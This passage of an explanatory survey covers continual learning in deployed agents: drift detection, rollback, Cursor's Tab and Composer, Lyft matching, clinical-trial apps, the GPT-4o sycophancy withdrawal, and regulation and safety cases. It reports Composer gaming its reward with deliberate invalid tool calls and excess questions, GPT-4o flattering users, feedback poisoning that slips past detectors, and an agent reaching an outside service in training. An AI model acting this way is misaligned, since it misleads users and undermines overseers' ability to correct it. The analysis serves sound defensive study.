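Some agents learn only when their surroundings have changed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a robot that uses its prediction errors to decide when to learn. The robot has a world model, a network that predicts its next 15 observations and rewards. If the average error for either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the robot starts updating both its policy and the world model. It stops when its reward, its prediction errors and several internal training measures have settled.

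They tested the method on three robots:

- A simulated two-legged walker lost half the gear ratio in one joint. It was walking again within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, but earned slightly less reward than before.
- A simulated four-legged robot had three motors in one leg reduced to a third of their speed. Its walk became stable again after about four minutes on average. In one additional run the measures never settled, and the system abandoned the adaptation.
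- A real model car, a tenth of normal size, had learned to drive only in simulation. On the real track it drove jerkily and crashed, and its driving became stable after about eight minutes of further learning.

A second test with the car exposed a weakness in the detector. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip, and the reward fell by about 20%. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning rose sharply, but the average error over all observations barely changed. Similarly, for a coding assistant, an average over all requests could hide a change that affects only one library.

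The detector compares errors with a recent mean, so a slow enough change can shift the mean along with the errors and never cause an alarm. It also measures only how well the assistant predicts its environment, so it can miss a change in the policy. If the assistant starts to propose insecure edits and users accept them as before, its predictions about the users remain correct. To detect this, the operator has to test the edits or compare checkpoints on the same stored requests.

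Adaptation also changes the world model, so the detector changes with each round of learning. Something that would have caused an alarm before the update may count as normal afterwards. If an attacker caused the unusual experience, the detector may stop flagging the attack once the model has adapted to it.

Using an alarm to start learning is risky for the same reason. An attacker who can produce surprising inputs can choose when the agent learns and supply some of the experience it learns from. The method also leaves all experience from before the change out of the new training data, since it may describe conditions that no longer exist. As a result, nothing in that data helps the agent retain older behaviour. An operator could instead use the alarm to pause updates until someone has found the cause, although the agent would meanwhile perform badly in the changed environment.

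### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If a gate lets through a bad update, the operator can restore an earlier checkpoint. Thomas and colleagues' method includes a form of rollback. It keeps a list of every policy it has approved and always runs the one with the highest predicted performance, so it can return to an older policy if a new one performs poorly.

A restored checkpoint has the same weights as before, so its old test results apply again, but only in the environment where the operator obtained them. Ma and Wu call restoring a checkpoint a recovery action that doesn't guarantee that either the restored policy or the one it replaces still suits a changed environment. For example, the checkpoint of Domberg and Schildbach's car from before the adaptation had driven well in simulation, but restoring it on the real track would have brought back the policy that crashed. SPIN therefore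 forecasts the future performance of both the trusted policy and the candidate.

The operator also has to find a checkpoint from before the problem began. An update every two hours produces 84 checkpoints a week. If the bad behaviour has persisted since it first appeared, the operator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeat, which takes at most seven rounds. If the behaviour comes and goes between updates, the search can end at the wrong checkpoint. A poisoned checkpoint may also pass the test because its harmful behaviour is dormant.

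Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes every security fix the agent has learned since, so the operator has to run the current security suite on it before relying on the agent. Restoring the weights is also not enough if the agent will keep learning, because its stored experience and any reward model trained on user feedback may still contain the false ratings that caused the problem. The next updates can then teach the agent the same behaviour again.

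## Reports from systems that learn in use

Cursor and the ride-hailing company Lyft have published accounts of commercial agents that learn from real users, and a team of university researchers has published accounts of such agents in two clinical trials. OpenAI has explained why it withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on user ratings. The people who built or ran these systems wrote the accounts, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

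### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jain and colleagues reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. They mention no test that a checkpoint had to pass before release.

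The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but these figures don't show whether the edits they accepted were secure.

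Cursor trained the Tab model itself to decide when to make no suggestion, instead of using a separate filter. Jain and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, which found such a filter. It was a small model that scored each situation on 11 features and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Any update to Tab can change when it makes no suggestion. A separate filter is easier to test because its rule stays the same when the main model changes, although its scores may become less accurate.

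### Composer's five-hour cycle

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours, in which each update uses billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

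Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The updated Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and none of the three measures concerns security.

The reports also don't specify which earlier version the release tests use for comparison. If it is the previous checkpoint, small losses in performance could pass every test and add up over many cycles.

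Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of proposing an edit. Cursor expects later agents to work alone for longer, so users will judge finished tasks instead of single edits, and feedback will be less frequent. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. If an attacker poisoned the feedback for one of these versions, the damage would stay within that organisation, but it would have far fewer honest users to outweigh the false ratings.

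### Reward hacking in production

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to avoid low rewards without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. The average reward for a real attempt is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while the reward for an invalid call is in effect 0. Training makes the real attempt less likely, and some of the probability it loses goes to the invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered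 the problem.

A security filter could create the same loophole. If an operator discards every example in which a scanner finds an insecure edit, the agent never receives a penalty for such edits. On hard tasks, where an honest attempt usually earns a negative reward, it could learn to write insecure code because doing so avoids that negative reward. The operator should keep these examples and give them a low reward.

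In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because bad edits lowered its reward and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

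Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

The two cases support only part of this claim. Reward hacking happens because the reward does not fully capture what users want, and the argument assumes that it does. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown this. In the second case, the reward function favoured questions whether or not users wanted them. Cursor's staff had to change the training both times, and Jackson and colleagues don't report that user complaints led to either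 discovery.

Real users can still expose reward hacks that make an agent visibly less useful, provided the operator records their reactions, but they are much less likely to expose security problems. A programmer can see that Composer has asked a question instead of editing a file, but may not notice that a working edit leaves out an identity check. Some users may also reward the insecure edit on purpose, as the experiments on poisoned feedback showed.

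### Lyft's driver matching

Every few seconds, Lyft decides which open ride requests to match with which available drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by current and former Lyft employees, describes how the company made this system learn continuously. The paper describes it as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn in real time. Earlier systems at other companies learned from stored data and then ran unchanged for a period such as a week.

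The system learns V(s), the amount a driver who is free at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. After each match, it updates the value for the driver's starting point:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ discounts later earnings, and α sets the size of the update. Suppose the value is $100 in a suburb and $110 in the city centre, and a driver takes a $20 trip from the suburb to the centre. Without the discount, the trip was worth 20 + 110 − 100 = $30 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the suburb's value rises to $103. While a driver waits without a passenger, the value of the driver's location falls slightly. Lyft uses these values to weight each possible match and picks the set of matches with the highest total weight.

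This learner is much easier to inspect than a coding agent. Its values are sums of separate numbers for map squares, times of day and vehicle types, so staff can draw them on a map. Azagirre and colleagues rejected deep neural networks as not transparent enough for such an important system. A bad update can also do less damage, because it can produce poor matches but the system can still only match drivers with riders.

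Lyft tested the new algorithm with switchback experiments, which turn it on and off for everyone in a region. An ordinary A/B test would have given misleading results because both groups would have shared the same drivers. If the algorithm moved drivers to better places, riders in the control group would have benefited too. In a simplified version of the design, a random draw decides whether the algorithm is on in the first hour, the next hour gets the opposite setting, and a second week reverses the pattern. The team discarded data from just before and after each switch.

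Most measures took two or three hours to settle after the algorithm was turned on, so each period had to last more than four hours. A week therefore gave fewer than 42 periods per region, whereas one-hour periods would have given 168. The experiment ran for a month in 2021 and covered all of Lyft's regions.

When Lyft used the new algorithm, the share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The company introduced the algorithm everywhere in 2021.

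This experiment tested a system that was still learning, but it measured average results under ordinary conditions, and Azagirre and colleagues describe no test with an attacker. In one example, driver values in Miami rose around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to normal within days. A system that adapts this quickly to real demand might also adapt to fake demand.

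Azagirre and colleagues report that the first version left out some details of the market and recommended poor matches in "a nontrivial number of cases". They also explain that several teams at Lyft had to coordinate before the launch because the algorithm learns from any change in its surroundings. For a security tester, this means that a change to prices or driver bonuses can alter the matching policy even if nobody has touched the matching code.

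### Learning during a clinical trial

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Twice a day, a reinforcement learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, and sensors in the participant's toothbrush supply the data for the reward. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial between September 2023 and July 2024 with 79 participants, who each took part for 70 days. The algorithm updated one shared model every Sunday, using everyone's data.

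Unlike Cursor's learner, this one was subject to United States rules for publicly funded trials, which require researchers to register the design before the trial begins. Changing the algorithm partway through would also make the results hard to interpret or replicate. The learning rule therefore had to stay the same, although the policy could change every week. The researchers had to plan for faults in advance, because if the algorithm had found a loophole like Composer's, they could not have rewritten the reward function without departing from the registered design.

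*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sets out two duties for such an algorithm: to protect participants and to keep the data usable for later analysis. The paper argues that researchers can fully validate an online algorithm only after the trial ends, so they need monitoring and backup rules while it runs. Oralytics had three backup rules:

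- Each morning, the system drew up a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. If a participant's app couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had received.
- If the algorithm couldn't produce a schedule, the system decided on each prompt with a 50% chance.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the update.

The 50% rule protects the participants and keeps the data usable. Because the researchers know the exact probability of every prompt, they can still use decisions made under the rule to estimate the effect of prompting.

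The team's paper *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses the trial's monitoring system and a similar one for a second app, MiWaves, as case studies. MiWaves aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. Its trial had 122 participants for 30 days each, and its algorithm updated daily. The table lists the main faults in both trials.

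| Trial | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed on two occasions | Apps used their last saved schedule |
| Oralytics | The algorithm lost its database on three occasions, for unknown reasons | Affected participants got prompts with a 50% chance |
| Oralytics | Another program didn't wait for all the schedules and sent some participants blank ones | Staff noticed the missing prompts, and the team fixed the fault the next business day |
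| MiWaves | Nobody told the algorithm that staff had removed fraudulent participants, so it gave some people decisions meant for others | The team fixed the fault within a day |
| MiWaves | The computer ran out of memory during an update | The algorithm kept its old policy until the next day |

These faults all occurred in the software around the learner. None came from a policy that had learned something harmful, and a security test of a checkpoint would have missed them all. Some could also have affected what the algorithm learned. For example, training on data that belonged to the wrong participants could have introduced errors into the model that everyone shared.

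The backup rules did not protect all the data. In Oralytics, an engineering fault caused the data of seven participants to be stored incorrectly, and the researchers had to exclude those participants, 9% of the total, from their analysis.

Leaving faulty data out of an update worked better here than at Cursor because the algorithm could not cause the faults. It could only decide whether to send a prompt, which did not affect whether a database failed. By contrast, Composer's actions determined whether Cursor discarded an example, so Composer could learn to exploit the rule.

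Both trials also kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers chose these limits mainly to make the later statistics reliable, but the limits also meant that the algorithm could never learn to send a participant prompts all the time or stop sending them entirely, whatever data it received. They also avoid the main weakness of importance sampling, because the records contain many examples of both actions and no single decision can receive a weight above 0.8/0.2 = 4. This approach works because both actions are harmless. It would be unsafe for a coding assistant if one of the actions exposed a password, because the assistant would always have at least a 20% chance of taking that action.

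The trials also had alarms for too many or too few prompts. In Oralytics, staff looked for participants who had received a prompt at all 14 decision points in a week, or at none. A participant whose probability stayed at the permitted maximum of 0.8 would have received all 14 prompts by chance in about 4% of weeks. MiWaves raised an alarm when a participant received prompts at more than 80% of decision points, which would have happened in about 45% of weeks at the same constant probability. Neither trial recorded such an alarm, so the policies probably seldom stayed near their limits.

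Trella and colleagues had more protection against fake users than most commercial services do. The MiWaves team used automated tests to block bots, looked for duplicate internet addresses, and checked identity documents and social media accounts. Even so, it did not remove fraudulent participants until the first day of the trial, after the algorithm had registered them.

The Oralytics database stored every policy, the data behind each update, the probability of each action and the random seed used to select it. An investigator could use these records to work out why a participant received a particular prompt, even long after the policy had changed. Similar records would help the operator of a coding assistant trace an insecure edit to the update that made it likely.

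### The GPT-4o withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It was not a continual learner, because its policy was frozen between releases. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the incident shows what can happen when honest feedback is used as a reward.

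OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

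Adding a reward can reverse a model's preference. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher. If user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher.

The update generally scored well on stored test questions, including those about behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

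The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it partly measured what the model was trained to increase. Thumbs-up ratings were part of the new reward, and OpenAI also uses them to judge A/B tests. A model that learns to flatter people will do well on both the reward and the tests. Cursor's A/B tests may have the same weakness, since they also measure users' responses, which Composer's reward is based on. An operator needs at least one test whose result doesn't depend on whether users are pleased, such as a check for insecure code.

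OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An operator using Composer's five-hour cycle would produce nine more checkpoints in the two days that OpenAI needed to recognise the problem. Each would learn from users' reactions to an already sycophantic model, and many of those reactions would be positive. OpenAI's model stayed the same while staff investigated, and the company had a recent version to restore.

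After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. This is practical for OpenAI, which had released five major updates to the model in about a year. Its experts spend significant time with each new model, which they could hardly do if a new checkpoint arrived every five hours.

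### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning if its environment is too complex for it to find the best policy and it still receives a reliable reward. They consider a frozen policy risky because it either gets worse as the world changes or depends on people to notice the decline and retrain it. They also point out that safety rules change, and that a continual learner might adapt to new ones without training from scratch. They make an exception for agents with nothing left to learn, such as a program that has solved checkers.

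Their own experiment uses a simulated pendulum that an agent must swing upright and balance. In one version, rust builds up in the joint, so the agent needs more and more force. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps, while the other used a frozen copy of the first agent's policy, which the researchers replaced every 30,000 steps. Without rust, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had found a good policy, but with rust they did worse because the learner had learned each copied policy when the joint was easier to move.

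This result shows that even regularly replacing a frozen policy can be too slow. But in this case, friction in the joint kept increasing, the reward was always accurate, and there was no attacker. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. An operator could also replace the policy more often, or as soon as its performance fell.

The case for freezing is that testers can examine a policy thoroughly only if it stays the same. They can list the ways a frozen policy fails and measure how often each failure occurs, and the results remain valid under the same conditions. Users can't poison it between releases, since it doesn't learn from them. If something goes wrong, investigators can rerun the same policy to reproduce the failure.

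As Behdin and colleagues describe it, this view holds that testers can examine a frozen policy "exhaustively", but no one can try every input to a large neural network. The GPT-4o update also shows that a company can examine a frozen policy without rushing and still miss a serious problem. But the argument requires only that testers learn more about a policy that stays the same than about one that changes every few hours, which is hard to dispute.

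The systems described in the reports from Cursor, Lyft and Oralytics all worked well enough for their operators to keep them running. None of the reports compares a learning system with a frozen copy of itself, so they don't show whether continued learning helped.

| System | What learning can change | Time between updates | Comparison behind the reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Which edits to suggest, and when | 1.5 to 2 hours | New model against the previous one |
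| Composer | How a coding agent behaves in general | About 5 hours | Updated model against an earlier version |
| Lyft | The estimated value of a free driver at each place and time | Seconds | Learning system against the older matching method |
| Oralytics | The chance of a prompt, between 0.2 and 0.8 | A week | None, since every participant had the learner |

Lyft's 13% improvement may have come mostly from taking drivers' future earnings into account, which a system with frozen values could also do. Tab may have improved mostly through one period of training on user feedback. The figures show that these learners outperformed their predecessors, but not how much performance an operator would lose by freezing the policy and retraining it every week or month.

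How much harm a bad policy could do matters at least as much. Lyft and the clinical researchers let their systems learn only within a narrow range, so a mistaken update leads to a longer wait for a car or an unhelpful reminder, and the operator can correct it later. In such cases, the risk of continued learning is small, and Behdin and colleagues' argument is convincing.

Composer can write any code and run commands, so a single bad action could expose passwords or delete files. Its operator has much more reason to freeze the policy until a new checkpoint has passed a serious security test, even if that means updating less often. Alternatively, the operator could let only part of the agent learn. For example, the agent could keep learning when to offer a suggestion, while the part that writes the code stays frozen between tests.

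A reliable reward is also hard to ensure. OpenAI's account involves no attacker, and most of the ratings were presumably sincere, but they still rewarded the wrong behaviour. Operators therefore have to consider what their users' approval fails to measure, as well as whether someone might fake it.

Operators could measure the benefit of continued learning. Lyft could run a switchback experiment that alternates between the live values and a copy frozen a week earlier. Cursor could give some users a frozen checkpoint for a month and compare it with the live model on usefulness and on how often each proposes insecure code. If the frozen version were almost as useful, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk of releasing a new policy every few hours.

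## Laws, guidance and safety cases for systems that keep changing

Product safety rules are usually written for products that don't change after they are assessed. European aviation guidance covers only frozen models. The European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let manufacturers define in advance how a product may change. OpenAI has proposed that developers argue for the safety of a training run while the agent's policy is still changing.

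### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before releasing such a system, the provider (normally the company that develops it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring software carry out this assessment without an outside body.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces. As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's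 *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes in advance. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties.

It is unclear how precisely a provider has to describe future changes. The exception would cover almost any policy if "the ranking will adapt to employers' choices" were enough, but no continual learner could qualify if the provider had to list every future ranking. A workable description might fix the learning rule, limit how far any applicant's score may move from the tested version, and set an error rate at which updates stop. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a company-written article on artificialintelligenceact.eu, criticises the definition of a substantial modification as vague and says it leaves organisations uncertain.

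The rule also depends on the provider noticing a change. If an attacker's false feedback moves the agent's policy outside the documented limits and affects its compliance, the provider needs a new assessment, but will learn this only from a test that detects the change.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Hiring software could create such a feedback loop by learning from interviews that its own rankings led to. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It sets no numerical limit for either problem, so a provider has to decide how much false feedback the system should withstand.

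These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to take effect. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

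A coding assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but many coding assistants use general-purpose models, which the Act covers with separate rules. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has examined how to decide when a modified model should count as a new one. Regulators could compare the two models' overall abilities or their answers to individual questions. If both models answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly but miss entirely different ones, their scores are identical even though 400 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Comparing individual answers is therefore more informative for a security test.

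The Joint Research Centre also considers indirect measures based on how the developer altered the model. For example, the Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models use compute as a rough threshold. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A compute threshold would miss Hillel and colleagues' attack, which needed only 200 poisoned examples.

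### Change control plans for medical devices

If a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can authorise future changes together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The final guidance on these plans differs little from the draft, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025). The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

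Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the plan's contents: the planned modifications, the method for developing and checking them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells an app that suggests a nightly insulin dose and wants it to learn from each patient's blood-sugar readings. Its plan might contain the following:

1. Planned modifications: the app may move a patient's dose up to 10% above or below the dose that the released formula gives. It may not use new kinds of data or advise new groups of patients.
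2. Modification protocol: the learning rule may move the dose once a week, by at most 2% of the released dose. The protocol also specifies which readings count, which tests an update must pass, and how the company will inform users.
3. Impact assessment: the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. One risk is that a faulty sensor reports high blood sugar and teaches the app to suggest too much insulin.

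The guidance allows automatic updates in principle. It covers both changes that software makes by itself and changes that a person approves first. The manufacturer should state which kind it intends, and whether all devices will receive the same update or each will adapt to its own patient or hospital. But the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a general promise that the app will keep improving would not be enough. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must implement the changes exactly as planned.

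The 10% limit makes the insulin app much easier to test. If the released dose is 20 units, the app can suggest between 18 and 22. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, and the risk rises with the dose, so testers can use a policy that always suggests the highest permitted dose. If 300 patients each follow that policy for a month without a dangerous episode, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the monthly risk. The same bound holds for every policy the app could learn, provided that later patients resemble those in the test. Testers can check the risk of high blood sugar in the same way, using the lowest permitted dose.

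The limit on total change also restricts what an attacker can achieve. Someone who falsified the readings could raise the dose by 0.4 units a week, but the limit would stop it at 22 units after five weeks. Without the limit, the dose would reach 30 units after 25 weeks. The company has to enforce the limit in code that the learning rule can't alter.

Testers can't cover all of a coding assistant's future policies by testing one extreme, as they can with a highest dose, because its edits don't lie on a single scale from safe to dangerous. They could instead limit the distance d between policies, but nobody can compute d over every state of a large network.

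### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance for companies that want approval to use machine learning in aviation. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It deals with models that the developer trains and freezes before approval, so it offers no route to approval for a system that learns in flight. A developer could still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version.

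EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that work without a person present. This addition does not by itself permit learning in operation, because a developer can train an agent with reinforcement learning and then freeze it.

An inspector can easily check that a model is still frozen. The developer computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight changed, and the inspector compares it with the one on file. But a frozen model that recognises runways may still fail if an airport changes its markings. In its guidance, EASA therefore also asks developers to define the conditions in which the system should work and to monitor whether it stays within them. Behdin and colleagues' objection that frozen policies become outdated is weaker if pilots can take over when those conditions no longer hold.

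### Security guidance

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning attacks occur during training, while evasion attacks occur after deployment, when an attacker gives a finished model an input that causes a mistake. The taxonomy also separates attackers who control training data from those who can only send a model inputs and see its outputs.

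Online learning blurs both distinctions. An ordinary user of a frozen assistant can only send inputs and see outputs, but if the assistant learns from ratings, the user also controls part of the training data. A single input can serve both kinds of attack. An attacker's file might cause the assistant to propose an insecure edit, which becomes a training example if the user accepts it. Operators who use the taxonomy as a checklist should therefore test a deployed continual learner against training attacks as well.

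In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices concern significant actions that compromise an operator's controls and that an agent takes without being told to by the operator or an adversary. Harm from poisoned feedback is hard to classify under this definition, because an attacker caused the behaviour but may not have ordered any particular action. An operator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so the same emergency procedure should cover both cases.

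The agencies advise operators to preserve the model's weights and environment for investigators, and to check monitors and shutdown controls before restarting agents. If an agent keeps learning in deployment, its operator has to stop updates or save the checkpoint immediately, because the next update may replace the policy that investigators need to examine.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies the term to training as well as deployment. A training run may need its own safety case because the agent can already use tools while its policy is changing.

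OpenAI proposed safety cases for its frontier reinforcement learning runs on 29 September 2026. Earlier that month, one of its agents had reached an outside service during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards:

- Alignment training: developers review the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
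- Containment: developers isolate the agents and repeatedly attack the isolation with checkpoints from the training run to find gaps.
- Monitoring: developers watch for harmful actions, keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically if there is a serious alarm.

Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Developers should also be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's outputs, for example as training data or to grade another model. A continual learner needs the same records because, even after the operator withdraws a bad checkpoint, its stored experience can influence later ones.

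OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the list but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would be especially useful for a continual learner, because a rise in blocked attempts could show, before any harm occurs, that the policy is getting worse.

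The proposal covers training but excludes deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were part of its process and described three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during research because it is less certain how the model will behave, and it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A continual learner like Composer can't be isolated in this way because it learns from work for real users, so training and public release happen at the same time.

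Some containment can continue after release. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) describes an Nvidia platform that sets boundaries outside the agent and can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to cross them. These boundaries stay in place when the agent's policy is updated. But they can't detect an insecure edit to a file that the agent has permission to change.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes failures that the existing tests had not covered. They appeared while employees had limited access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. The safety case for a continual learner would need a similar rule for stopping updates when a failure shows that its argument is wrong.

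Continued training can also be part of a safety argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an agent that learns through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the winner. The case makes four claims: the agent has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Online training is meant to support the third claim by keeping the agent honest after release.

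The safety argument depends on how many errors the application can tolerate. Occasional errors might be acceptable in film recommendations, but not where a single error can expose a company's passwords. The argument also requires a reliable source of rewards, since Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that false rewards can steer even a no-regret learner in some environments.

### The evidence each approach needs

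| Approach | What the operator has to show | What current tests can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid changes | The tested checkpoint is safe enough and is still the one in use | Good evidence, if conditions in use resemble those in the test |
| Set limits in advance | Every policy within the limits is safe enough, and the learner can't leave them | Good evidence for a few simple outputs, such as a dose, but not for a coding agent |
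| Argue for safety continuously | Each new checkpoint is safe enough, or other safeguards will prevent serious harm | Partial evidence about regressions, and little about new attacks |

Operators can't easily collect enough evidence to maintain a continuous safety argument for a rapidly changing coding agent, because update gates need many episodes to detect rare failures and rerunning old attacks doesn't rule out new ones.

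An operator can use several safeguards together, but their combined error rate is hard to estimate. Suppose an update gate misses 10% of harmful updates and a monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 2% of harmful updates. If the monitor misses every harmful update that gets past the gate, both miss 10%. This could happen if both safeguards relied on user approval and an attacker's edits pleased users. A safety case that multiplies the two rates therefore needs evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons.

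Outside assessors can test some of these claims, but they work much more slowly than a continual learner changes. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. An agent on Composer's five-hour cycle would produce about 580 checkpoints in that time.

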